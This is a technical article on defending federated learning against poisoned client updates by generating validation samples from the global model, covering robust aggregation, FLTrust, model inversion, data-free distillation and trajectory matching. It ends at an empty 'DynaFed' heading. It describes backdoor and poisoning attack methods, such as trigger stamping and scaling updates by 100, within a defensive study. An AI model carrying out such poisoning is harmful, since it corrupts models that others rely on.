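# Reconstructing validation data from the global model in federated learning

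## Why a federated server needs validation data it does not have

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay spread over many devices or organisations. The participants, called clients, train the model on their own data and send the changed parameters, but not the data, to a central server that coordinates the training. A keyboard maker can use this method to improve next-word prediction without collecting what people type. But some clients may send parameters that damage the shared model, and a server with no data of its own has little to check them against. One proposed remedy is for the server to compute its own test data from the shared model.

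### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. The justification was the principle of data minimisation, under which the server should receive only what it needs to improve the model, and an update is enough for that.

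In round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current global model, a vector of parameters $w_t$. Each of these clients splits its data into small batches and, for every batch $b$, takes one step of gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse, and $\eta$ is the step size. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ returns its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what it has received, weighting each client by its number of examples $n_k$:

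$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. A client can equally well send the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$; both versions go by the name of client update.

The server receives only a list of numbers from each client. The examples and the training both stay on the device, so the server cannot confirm that a client's labels are right, or even that the client ran gradient descent. In their survey *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022) count the server's lack of raw data among the main reasons harmful updates are hard to detect.

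### Untargeted poisoning and backdoors

Plain averaging offers no resistance to poisoning, in which clients send harmful updates. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, note that an attacker with a single client can move the averaged model anywhere. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave arbitrarily. An attacker who knows roughly what the other clients will send can calculate the update needed to produce the average it wants.

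Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude version in which each malicious client sends the average honest update multiplied by $-\lambda$. With eight honest clients, two malicious ones, equal weights and $\lambda = 4$, the updates cancel ($8 - 2 \times 4 = 0$) and the global model does not change. A larger $\lambda$ moves the model in the opposite direction to the average honest update.

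A backdoor is harder to notice because a server that checks only overall accuracy can miss it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Each malicious client copied some of its training images, stamped a fixed pattern (the trigger) on the copies and relabelled them as the digit 0. It then trained on its original data plus the copies and multiplied the resulting update by 100. Such attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trigger-bearing inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Under plain averaging, the ASR was 1.00, while the error rate on ordinary digits was 0.02, slightly lower than the 0.04 that the same system reached with no attack.

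### Comparing updates with one another

One family of defences uses only the updates and discounts outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is now the number of updates and $f$ an upper limit on the number of malicious ones, and keeps only the update with the smallest sum. MultiKrum, a variant, keeps several.

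These rules reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cao and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.16 for plain averaging, 0.24 for the trimmed mean, 0.25 for the median and 0.54 for Krum. Attacks that Fang and colleagues had designed against each of the last three rules raised their error rates to 0.72, 0.75 and 0.90 respectively, and 0.90 is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Krum and the trimmed mean did this badly even though the experimenters supplied the exact number of malicious clients, which no real server knows.

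Uneven client data make the problem worse. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client draws its examples independently from the same distribution, so the loss on one client's data matches, on average, the loss on all clients' data. This no longer holds when data are non-IID. If one client has mostly images of dogs and another has mostly ships, their honest updates point in different directions. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) observe in *FLShield* that honest updates can then look more deviant than malicious ones.

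There is a mathematical floor under this problem. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, cite a lower bound for rules that work from the updates alone,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{w} - \mu \rVert^2 \ge \varepsilon \rho^2,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the rule's output, $\mu$ the honest average, $\varepsilon$ the malicious share of clients and $\rho$ a measure of how far apart the honest updates lie. The intuition is that malicious clients can pose as a legitimate minority with unusual data, and the further apart the honest clients are, the more room there is to pose. Once half the clients are malicious, the error can grow without limit.

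Experimenters usually set how unevenly the data is split among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. For each class, they draw each client's share of the examples. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares are. At $\alpha = 100$ they are nearly equal, while at $\alpha = 0.1$ a few clients get most of a class. Zafar and colleagues ran the same defences at both settings. The table gives the defences' accuracies on CIFAR-10, without an attack and with 20% of clients reversing the sign of their updates.

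| Rule | α = 100, no attack | α = 100, attack | α = 0.1, no attack | α = 0.1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| MultiKrum | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Uneven data cause some of the fall by slowing down honest training. But the attack also does more harm when the data are more uneven. With the median, it causes a drop of 6 points at $\alpha = 100$ and 22 points at $\alpha = 0.1$. With MultiKrum, the drop is 10 points at $\alpha = 100$ and 32 points at $\alpha = 0.1$.

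The trend does not hold in every experiment. On MNIST, with 30% of clients training on flipped labels, the median scored 0.11 at $\alpha = 100$ and 0.96 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the reverse of what the theory suggests. Chance in the sampling may be part of the reason. The server drew 10 of 100 clients each round, so malicious clients would be the majority in about 4% of draws, or about eight rounds in a run of 200, and a rule that follows the majority would then follow them.

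### Testing updates against reference data

A server with a few trusted examples does not need an honest majority. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each update $u$ (here the gradient that a client sends) by its effect on the loss over a small batch that the server holds:

$$\text{score}(u) = f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u) - c\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

The first two terms give the drop in the batch loss $f_r$ when the server applies the update with step size $\gamma$. The last term, with a small constant $c$, penalises large updates. The server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. The convergence proof holds with as few as one honest client, provided $b$ is at least the number of malicious clients. The experiments on CIFAR-10 used batches of only four images.

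However, the proof requires the batch loss to be an unbiased estimate of the loss over all the training data. When clients hold different data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server has the entire training set, as when a coordinator divides its own data among volunteers. A federated server does not have the clients' training data.

FLTrust, the defence that Cao and colleagues propose, uses a clean sample of about 100 examples, the root dataset. The server trains on it just as a client would and obtains an update of its own, $g_0$. Each client update $g_i$ then receives a trust score

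$$TS_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big),$$

so an update that points away from the server's own counts for nothing. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$, which makes it pointless to multiply one by 100, and takes their average weighted by trust score. With 20% malicious clients the error on CIFAR-10 stayed at or below 0.20 under every attack in the study, including one designed against FLTrust itself. The ASR never exceeded 0.03 on any of six datasets. A hundred examples are no substitute for the clients' data, however: a model that learned from the root dataset alone had an error of 0.21 on MNIST, where FLTrust reached 0.05.

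An unrepresentative root dataset can remove FLTrust's protection while accuracy without an attack still looks acceptable. Cao and colleagues skewed the root dataset towards one class. When 60% of it came from that class, the error on CIFAR-10 without an attack rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, but the error under an attack designed against FLTrust rose from 0.20 to 0.68. At 80%, the model was no better than guessing even without an attack. The root data must also be clean, and Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if somebody poisons the data.

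Good reference data are not sufficient either. Fang and colleagues used a validation set in the most direct way, by discarding the client updates that most increased the global model's error rate or loss on it. Rejecting updates by loss worked better than rejecting them by error rate. It stopped attacks the researchers had designed against the trimmed mean, but it was not effective enough against those they had designed against Krum.

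### Where the reference data would come from

Cao and colleagues answer that a hundred examples are cheap to collect. A company can pay people to label digits, and Google had its employees type on its keyboard to create such a set. This is a good answer for digits, and a server that can collect data this way probably should.

Assuming that the server has clean validation data works less well for the applications that motivated federated learning. McMahan and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where data on devices are better than the data available in a data centre. For example, the language of chat messages differs from that of Wikipedia, and the photos people take on their phones probably differ from those they post on Flickr. If the server could easily collect representative examples, there would be much less reason to use federated learning. If it asks clients for a sample, it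 will hold the private data that the method was meant to leave on their devices. Kabir and colleagues therefore say that assuming clean server-side data is often impractical and conflicts with the fundamentals of federated learning.

The clients could do the testing themselves. In FedReview, by Zheng and colleagues, the server sends the updates to clients chosen at random as reviewers. They rank the updates by loss on their own data, and a majority vote decides which ones to drop. The data stays with the clients, but the scheme again depends on an honest majority, now among the reviewers. It also reveals each client's update to other clients, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an individual update. FLShield avoids this by showing its validators only blends of several updates, but it is more complex and still has to deal with validators that lie.

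### The global model as a source of samples

The server does hold the global model, which the clients' data have shaped. A classifier that tells shirts from shoes must contain information about what distinguishes them. Zafar and colleagues propose to build the whole validation set from that information. Their server trains a generator, a second network that turns random noise and a chosen label into an image, until the global model assigns the image to that label. It then scores every client update on the generated images. The process uses neither client data nor outside data. It is related to model inversion, which optimises inputs until a trained model responds as it would to a chosen class, and to data-free distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs on generated inputs. However, earlier poisoning may already have corrupted the global model used to train the generator.

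To replace a root dataset, reconstructed samples must have correct labels, because an honest update can raise the loss on a mislabelled sample and lead the server to penalise an honest client. They must also cover all classes. Otherwise the server can't measure damage to the missing classes, and the skewed root datasets show how much protection this can remove. Finally, the samples must separate harmful updates from honest ones, which is difficult. Even with real validation data, the rejection rules of Fang and colleagues let some attacks through, and an update with a backdoor may do very well on samples that lack the trigger.

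Finally, the samples must not expose clients' private data. A sample that reproduced a client's photograph would make excellent validation data, but it would undo the benefit of keeping the photograph on the phone. This requirement conflicts with the others because more faithful samples may reveal more about clients.

Two rates measure how well a set of samples separates updates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious updates that the server rejects, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest updates that it accepts:

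$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{malicious updates rejected}}{\text{all malicious updates}}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{honest updates accepted}}{\text{all honest updates}}$$

TPR and TNR mean little without each other. Zafar and colleagues tested a variant of their defence that accepted an update only if its score on the generated images passed a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 100$, this variant had a TPR of 1.00 under every attack, but its TNR was 0.03, so the server also rejected 97% of the honest updates. The global model's final accuracy was about 0.57, compared with 0.88 when the threshold moved with each round's scores.

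## Generating samples from the current global model

The server generates samples by keeping the global model's parameters fixed and changing the input until the loss is small. Ordinary training changes the parameters instead. The same software can do both, because backpropagation can calculate how each pixel affects the loss, as well as each parameter.

### Optimising an input or a generator

Write $f_w(x)$ for the class probabilities that the global model, with parameters $w$, gives for an input $x$. The server chooses a label $y$ and looks for an input that the model assigns to it:

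$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \big[-\log f_w(x)_y + R(x)\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. It is zero when the model gives the chosen label a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The optional term $R(x)$ penalises inputs that are implausible in some other respect. The basic loop is short:

1. The server freezes $w$ and picks a label $y$.
2. It fills $x$ with random noise.
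3. It runs $x$ through the model and computes the loss.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ and takes a small step against it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, then stores the pair $(x, y)$.

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) used 2,000 such steps for each batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images. Larger images need much more computing. Generating 215,000 samples for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 2,800 hours on one graphics processor. A variant that starts at low resolution made 84 images in six minutes, so a set the size of FLTrust's root dataset would take about seven minutes per round. That would be practical if the server's rounds are long.

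The alternative is to train a generator $G_\theta$, which receives noise $z$ and a label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[-\log f_w(G_\theta(z, y))_y\big]$$

The server draws a batch of noise and labels, generates inputs, runs them through the frozen model and updates only $\theta$. After training the generator, the server needs only a single pass through it to produce each new sample. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) prefer generators for this reason in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, since direct optimisation solves a separate problem for every image. The global model changes each round, so the server must keep adjusting the generator, but it can start from the previous round's version. The defence of Zafar and colleagues uses this loss with no further terms.

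### The right label and the wrong distribution

Cross-entropy constrains only what the model responds to. Take a classifier with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose probability for class 1 is

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(2x_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1}}.$$

At $x_1 = 3$ this gives $p = 0.998$, whatever $x_2$ is. The gradient of the loss is $-2(1-p)$ with respect to $x_1$ and zero with respect to $x_2$, so $x_2$ keeps its random starting value however long the loop runs.

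Suppose the real examples of class 1 lie near $(1, 5)$. The model gives them $p = 0.88$ and a loss of 0.127. The artificial point $(3, 0)$ has a loss of only 0.0025, so minimising the loss moves samples away from the real data. A larger $x_1$ would reduce the loss further.

This matters when the server tests an update. Suppose a malicious client returns the model $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1 - x_2)$. It misclassifies the real examples, giving them a class 1 probability of 0.05, but it passes the test because its probability at the generated sample $(3, 0)$ is 0.998. More optimisation would not help, because the original model's parameters contain no information about $x_2$. The server needs another source of information about where the data lie.

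### Image priors and batch-normalisation statistics

Researchers usually judge generated samples by using them for data-free distillation. A new network, the student, starts from random parameters and learns from the original model, the teacher, using only these samples. The student's accuracy on real test images measures how much it learned from them. Yin and colleagues added terms to the sample-generation loss one at a time and measured the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. VGG-11, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 are standard image classifiers.

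| Terms in the loss | VGG-11 teacher and student | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| + image priors | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| + batch-normalisation statistics | 84.2% | 91.4% |
| + teacher-student disagreement | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Teacher itself | 92.3% | 95.4% |

Image priors are general assumptions about what pictures look like. One penalises total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, and so suppresses speckle. Another penalises the squared size of the pixel values. In the two-feature example, a penalty of $0.1\lVert x \rVert^2$ would stop $x_1$ from growing and settle it at about 1.06, which is close to the real value only because the chosen weight happens to be 0.1. It would also set $x_2$ to 0, which is still wrong. Priors can be used with any network architecture, but total variation makes sense only for inputs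 whose neighbouring values are related.

Batch normalisation supplies better information. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel of a network's internal activations using the channel's mean and variance over the current batch. During training it also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which the finished model uses to make predictions. These averages are a crude summary of the training data, and anyone who has the model has them too. The method of Yin and colleagues, DeepInversion, penalises a batch of generated images $\hat{X}$ whose statistics differ from the stored ones:

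$$R_{\text{BN}}(\hat{X}) = \sum_l \big\lVert \mu_l(\hat{X}) - \mu_l^{\text{stored}} \big\rVert_2 + \sum_l \big\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{X}) - \sigma_l^{2,\,\text{stored}} \big\rVert_2$$

where $l$ runs over the layers. If the two-feature classifier had such a layer on its raw inputs, the layer would store the mean of $x_2$, and the penalty would pull the generated values towards it. But the stored mean covers all classes together. It does not determine which class has which value of $x_2$.

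The statistics also made the images much less specific to one network. With priors alone, ImageNet samples from a ResNet-50 scored 100% on that network but only 28.0% on a ResNet-18 and 6.7% on a VGG-11. With the statistics term, the last two figures rose to 94.4% and 80.1%. This matters for checking updates because every client returns a slightly different network. A client's model starts as a copy of the global model and resembles it far more than a VGG-11 resembles a ResNet-50. But if a sample is classified correctly by only one exact set of parameters, even honest training will raise the loss on it.

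Matching the statistics alone can give a student most of its accuracy. In *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020), a student trained with a generator whose only objective was to match such statistics reached 94.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding a class term raised this only to 95.02%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a DeepInversion student reached 73.8%, compared with the teacher's 77.3%.

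### When the statistics are missing or misleading

The largest gain in the table depends on stored averages, which a federated model may not have. Some networks use group or layer normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each example and stores none. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, normally use layer normalisation. They can still be inverted, and *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) presents an efficient method for vision transformers. But the server has no stored averages to match and must rely on the other terms.

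A model that does have batch normalisation may have the wrong statistics. Suppose two clients hold equally many examples. In one channel, the first client's activations have mean $-2$ and variance 1, and the second client's have mean 2 and variance 1. A server that averages these values like ordinary parameters gets mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the combined data is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2 = 1 + 4 = 5,$$

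where $K$ is the number of clients and $\bar{\mu}$ the average of their means. Plain averaging leaves out the second sum, which grows as the clients become less alike. Generated samples that match the averaged statistics would cluster around 0, where neither client has much data.

The server can correct this error if it receives each client's mean and variance, because it can then compute the pooled variance itself. Clients also compute their statistics under their own locally trained parameters, so the activations these describe can differ from those in the averaged model, which the server needs to match. This error is harder to remove. A malicious client can also send false statistics. If clients don't share their statistics, as may happen when their data differ a lot, the server has none to match, just as if the model had no batch normalisation.

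These problems follow from the arithmetic of averaging, which doesn't show how much they reduce sample quality in practice. But Yin and colleagues inverted models trained on all the data in one place, so their accuracies are probably too optimistic for a server whose clients have very uneven data.

### Covering the classes and the variety within them

Chen and colleagues' method, DAFL, works without stored statistics. Its generator receives noise but no label, and its loss has three terms:

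$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(y_i, t_i) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \lVert f_i \rVert_1 \;-\; \beta\, H_{\text{info}}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the teacher's output for sample $i$, $t_i$ is the class with the highest probability in that output, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between them. Minimising this one-hot term favours samples that the teacher assigns to one class with high probability. The activation term rewards large values of $f_i$, the features just before the final layer, because trained filters tend to respond more strongly to real images than to noise. $H_{\text{info}}$ is the entropy of the average output, which is highest when the samples fall evenly into all classes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

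Chen and colleagues tested the combinations on MNIST, with a teacher that scored 98.9%.

| Terms used to train the generator | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.0% |
| One-hot | 78.8% |
| Activation | 16.0% |
| Class balance | 88.1% |
| One-hot and activation | 42.1% |
| Activation and class balance | 95.5% |
| One-hot and class balance | 97.3% |
| All three | 98.2% |

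Without the balance term, training the generator made results worse overall. The generator could satisfy the other terms by producing whichever classes were easiest. A validation set with this imbalance would fail in the same way as a skewed root dataset.

The table also shows that success on MNIST is weak evidence that samples are good, since a student trained only on the output of an untrained generator reached 88%. On CIFAR-10, students trained on random noise reached only 14.9%, while DAFL reached 92.2% and the teacher 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DAFL reached 74.5% and the teacher 77.8%.

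A server that chooses the labels can balance them directly or draw them in any other proportions. In *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2021) feed each label to the generator and penalise the generator when the teacher predicts another class. To match the clients' label proportions, the server would have to know them, and it normally does not. An even split is arguably better for validation, because worse performance on a rare class would hardly show in a representative sample.

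Balanced labels do not prevent a generator from returning the same picture of a dog every time. *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) notes that class and batch-normalisation terms alone can yield duplicate or irrelevant samples. One remedy is to look for inputs on which two networks disagree. Zero-shot knowledge transfer (ZSKT), which Micaelli and Storkey proposed in 2019, trains a generator adversarially for this purpose. The objective has the form

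$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[D\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

where $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the student and $D$ a measure of the difference between their outputs. The generator changes to increase the difference, then the student changes to reduce it, and the two steps alternate. As the student masters one kind of input, the generator has to find another. The last addition in Yin and colleagues' table uses the same idea within DeepInversion, and it raised accuracy by 6.6 points for the VGG-11 pair and 1.9 for the ResNets. Disagreement needs a second network but no particular layers in the first.

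*Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021), or CMI, uses contrastive learning to encourage diversity directly. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and dissimilar features for different images. In inversion, the same comparison can penalise samples that are too hard to tell apart. This requires alterations that preserve the label and a network that supplies the features. It does not require batch normalisation, although a designer can combine the two.

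More variety may not help the server, because samples can differ in ways unrelated to the clients' data. The 2024 method adds a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. If that model was trained on outside images, the samples no longer come from the global model alone, and the server has in effect brought in external data.

### Data-free distillation in federated learning

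Researchers first brought these methods into federated learning to cope with uneven data and mismatched devices. Zhu, Hong and Zhou (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, introduced FedGen, in which the server trains a generator to help the clients learn. The method splits each model into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a short list of numbers, and a prediction layer, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. The generator produces the numbers directly and never makes an image:

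$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{y,z}\Big[\ell\Big(\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k g(G(z, y); \theta_k^p)\Big),\, y\Big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the raw output of client $k$'s prediction layer, with parameters $\theta_k^p$, and softmax converts the average into probabilities. Clients also report how many examples of each label they used, so the server can draw labels in the same proportions. The server sends the generator to the clients, and each client trains on its own examples plus generated features.

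This improved accuracy, most clearly with uneven data. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the global model reached 72.2% at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 66.2% for federated averaging. On MNIST, the gain was 2.9 points at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.7 at $\alpha = 1$. In a two-dimensional demonstration with three clients, the generated points came closer to the true distribution than the two-feature example would suggest, though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

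FedGen's samples would still make a poor check on updates. They enter the model after the feature extractor, so their loss depends only on the prediction layer and would not change even if a malicious client scrambled every earlier layer. Zhu and colleagues had good reason to generate features, since they wanted to save computation and avoid revealing the clients' inputs. But a server has to generate full inputs to test the whole model.

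FedZKT, by Zhang, Wu and Yuan (2021), in *FedZKT*, does generate whole inputs. It lets each device use a different architecture, which rules out averaging the parameters. In each round, the server

1. collects the client models and averages their outputs;
2. adjusts a generator to increase the difference between this average and the global model's output;
3. adjusts the global model to reduce the difference, and alternates steps 2 and 3;
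4. uses the generator's images to pass the result back into a separate model for each client.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the difference between the models' outputs is measured. Zhang and colleagues compared three measures on CIFAR-10, with five classes on each device. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure for probabilities, gave 48.2% accuracy because its gradient shrinks as the models become more alike. Absolute differences between raw outputs gave 14.6% because training became unstable. Absolute differences between probabilities gave 63.9%. The same measure reached 78.0% when the data was split evenly at random across devices.

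A server can also use public images instead of generated ones. Zhang and colleagues compared FedZKT with FedMD, a method that distils on a public dataset. FedMD reached 67.3% accuracy with CIFAR-100 as the public data, but only 20.4% with photographs of house numbers. Yin and colleagues removed half the filters of an ImageNet model and retrained the rest on different sets of images. Generated images restored the accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 66.0% for unlabelled photographs from another collection and 69.8% for ImageNet pictures. Generated samples thus work better than badly matched public images but can work worse than well-matched ones, so a server that has a closely matched public dataset should try it first.

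Later methods moved the generator to the clients. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Fusion*, point out that FedGen's label counts reveal additional information about the clients. In their scheme, each client trains its own generator against a global model, with one-hot and activation terms like those of DAFL. In *FedDTG*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), clients train generators using their real data, and the server averages the generators. Such samples contain more information than the global model, but a server cannot simply use them for validation, because malicious clients would then help produce the validation data.

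### Good training material can be a poor test

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities. If the teacher rates an image as 60% cat and 40% dog, the student can learn from that without anyone deciding what the image shows. A server that generated the same image under the label "cat" treats that label as the truth. An honest update that lowers the probability of "cat" to 45% then gets a higher loss, even though the image is ambiguous.

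Searching for points where the old and new models disagree can make this worse. In the two-feature example, suppose an honest client learns that $x_2$ is informative and returns $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1 + 0.5x_2)$. On the real examples near $(1, 5)$, the probability of the correct class rises from 0.88 to 0.99. But the generator could well propose $(1, -10)$, which the old model assigns to class 1 with probability 0.88 and the new one with probability only 0.05. The server would count this as an error, although no real example lies near the point and the global model's label does not establish which model is right.

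Samples with very low loss also make it hard to measure how much an update improves the model. At $(3, 0)$ the global model's loss is 0.0025, so no update can reduce it by more than that. On the real examples, the honest client reduced the loss from 0.127 to 0.011. A score such as Zeno's, which rewards updates for lowering the loss, would barely reflect this improvement if it were computed on such samples. It could still detect damage, but only if the damage raises the loss at the sampled points.

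The teachers in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yin and Chen and their colleagues were already 92% to 96% accurate, but a federated server usually begins with random parameters, and in the first rounds the global model's labels are close to arbitrary. Even without an attacker, samples from that stage would give the server very little information. The server could wait until the model is reasonably accurate before it starts rejecting updates, but it would need another defence in the meantime.

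For these reasons, a student's accuracy is only indirect evidence that its training samples would make a good validation set. The samples' appearance is no more reliable. Yin and colleagues describe DAFL's images as unrecognisable, yet DAFL students scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10. Zafar and colleagues likewise expect their samples to look unrealistic to people but still be useful to the model. In an experiment where real data are available, a more direct check is to rank the same updates using generated samples and then real ones, and compare the two rankings.

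### Text and tabular data

The accuracies in this section all come from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about the next-word prediction that McMahan and colleagues had in mind. Data-free distillation methods do exist for text, including one for text classification that CMI cites. But a sentence is a sequence of discrete words, so a small gradient step from one word does not lead to another. One workaround is to optimise embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to represent words, but the results may lie between words and not correspond to any real sentence. Total variation and random crops also have no direct equivalent in text.

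Tabular data, such as medical or bank records, show the problem in the two-feature example most plainly. A column that the global model ignores receives no gradient, so its generated values come only from the noise or the prior. Columns may also depend on one another, as age depends on date of birth, and a classifier can be accurate without representing that dependence. If the network has a batch-normalisation layer on its inputs, the server can recover each column's mean and variance, but not the relations between columns. A designer can sensibly add known ranges and rules by hand, but these come from the designer's knowledge of the records rather than from the global model.

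## Generating samples that reproduce observed parameter changes

The server usually has the global models from all earlier rounds as well as the current one, because it computed them and can keep them. The difference between two saved models shows how the clients' data changed the parameters between those rounds, so the server can look for artificial data that would have changed them in the same way.

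These movements can contain information that the latest model has lost. The two-feature classifier $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$ gives $x_2$ no weight, so inverting it reveals nothing about $x_2$. But the weight on $x_2$ may have moved during training before it returned to zero. A step of gradient descent changes that weight by

$$\eta \cdot \text{mean}\big[(y - p)\,x_2\big],$$

where $y$ is the true label (1 or 0) and $p$ the predicted probability of class 1, so each movement depended on the $x_2$ values in the data. Early rounds can be useful for the same reason. A global model that still classifies badly is a poor guide to what a shirt looks like, but real shirts helped to determine how its parameters changed.

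### Trajectory matching

The technique comes from dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples. Pi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DYNAFED*, adapted it for a federated server. Let $w_t$ and $w_{t+s}$ be two global models saved $s$ rounds apart, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the artificial inputs and their labels. The server solves

$$\min_{X,Y}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[d\big(A(X, Y, w_t, s'),\; w_{t+s}\big)\Big]$$

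Here $A(X, Y, w_t, s')$ is the model that results from $s'$ steps of ordinary training on the samples, starting from $w_t$. The function $d$ measures the distance between two sets of parameters, and the expectation averages over starting rounds. One training loop runs inside another:

1. The server fills $X$ with random noise and gives each sample equal probabilities for all labels.
2. It picks a random starting round $t$ and copies $w_t$.
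3. In the inner loop, it trains the copy on the samples for $s'$ steps and obtains $\tilde{w}$.
4. It measures the distance between $\tilde{w}$ and $w_{t+s}$.
5. In the outer update, it computes the gradient of this distance with respect to $X$ and $Y$ and takes a small step against it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

Because the server optimises the labels as well as the inputs, a finished sample may be 60% "cat" and 40% "dog".

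The outer update takes a lot of computation and memory because the samples affect the distance only through the inner training, so the server has to differentiate through every inner step. For one step of size $\eta$, the derivative of $\tilde{w}$ with respect to the inputs is $-\eta\,\partial^2 \ell / \partial w\, \partial X$. Each further step requires another application of the chain rule and another intermediate model to be stored. Pi and colleagues therefore match short segments instead of the whole training history. They also allow $s'$ to be larger than $s$, since a small artificial dataset needs a different number of steps to move the model as far as the clients' data did.

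### A match does not recover the record

Take a model with one parameter $w$, which predicts $y$ as $wx$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $(wx - y)x$. Suppose the server sees $w$ move from 0 to 0.2 in one step of size 0.1. At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-xy$, so the step leads to $w = 0.1xy$, and a match requires

$$xy = 2.$$

The client's record may have been $(1, 2)$, but $(2, 1)$, $(4, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -2)$ fit equally well. Which one the server finds depends on where its search starts. From $(1, 1)$, the inner step gives $w = 0.1$, and the gradient of the squared distance is $-0.02$ with respect to both $x$ and $y$. The two values rise together until they reach $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The resulting sample reproduces the effect of training on the client's record but has different values from the record.

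This ambiguity can ruin a validation test. Suppose the true record is $(1, 2)$ and an honest client trains for one more step.

| Sample | Where a second step would take $w$ | Value of $w$ with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.38 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.125 |

The honest client returns $w = 0.38$. This lowers the loss on $(2, 1)$ from 0.18 to 0.03 but raises the loss on $(4, 0.5)$ from 0.045 to 0.52. A server that validated with $(4, 0.5)$ would reject the honest update, even though that sample reproduced the first parameter change exactly.

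With more saved models, fewer samples fit the observed changes. For any pair with $xy = 2$, the second step leads to $w = 0.4 - 0.02x^2$, so an observed value of 0.38 leaves only $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. These two have the same loss at every $w$, so they would work equally well as validation data.

Even a very long trajectory need not reveal the real data, though. If the clients hold the records $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, their average gradient is $w - 2$, which is also the gradient for the single record $(1, 2)$. The server could find $(1, 2)$ and never learn that no client holds it. The artificial record still ranks all updates as the real records would, because its loss differs from their average loss by a constant $\tfrac{1}{2}$. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, but the example shows that a sample can be useful without matching any real record.

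### DynaFed

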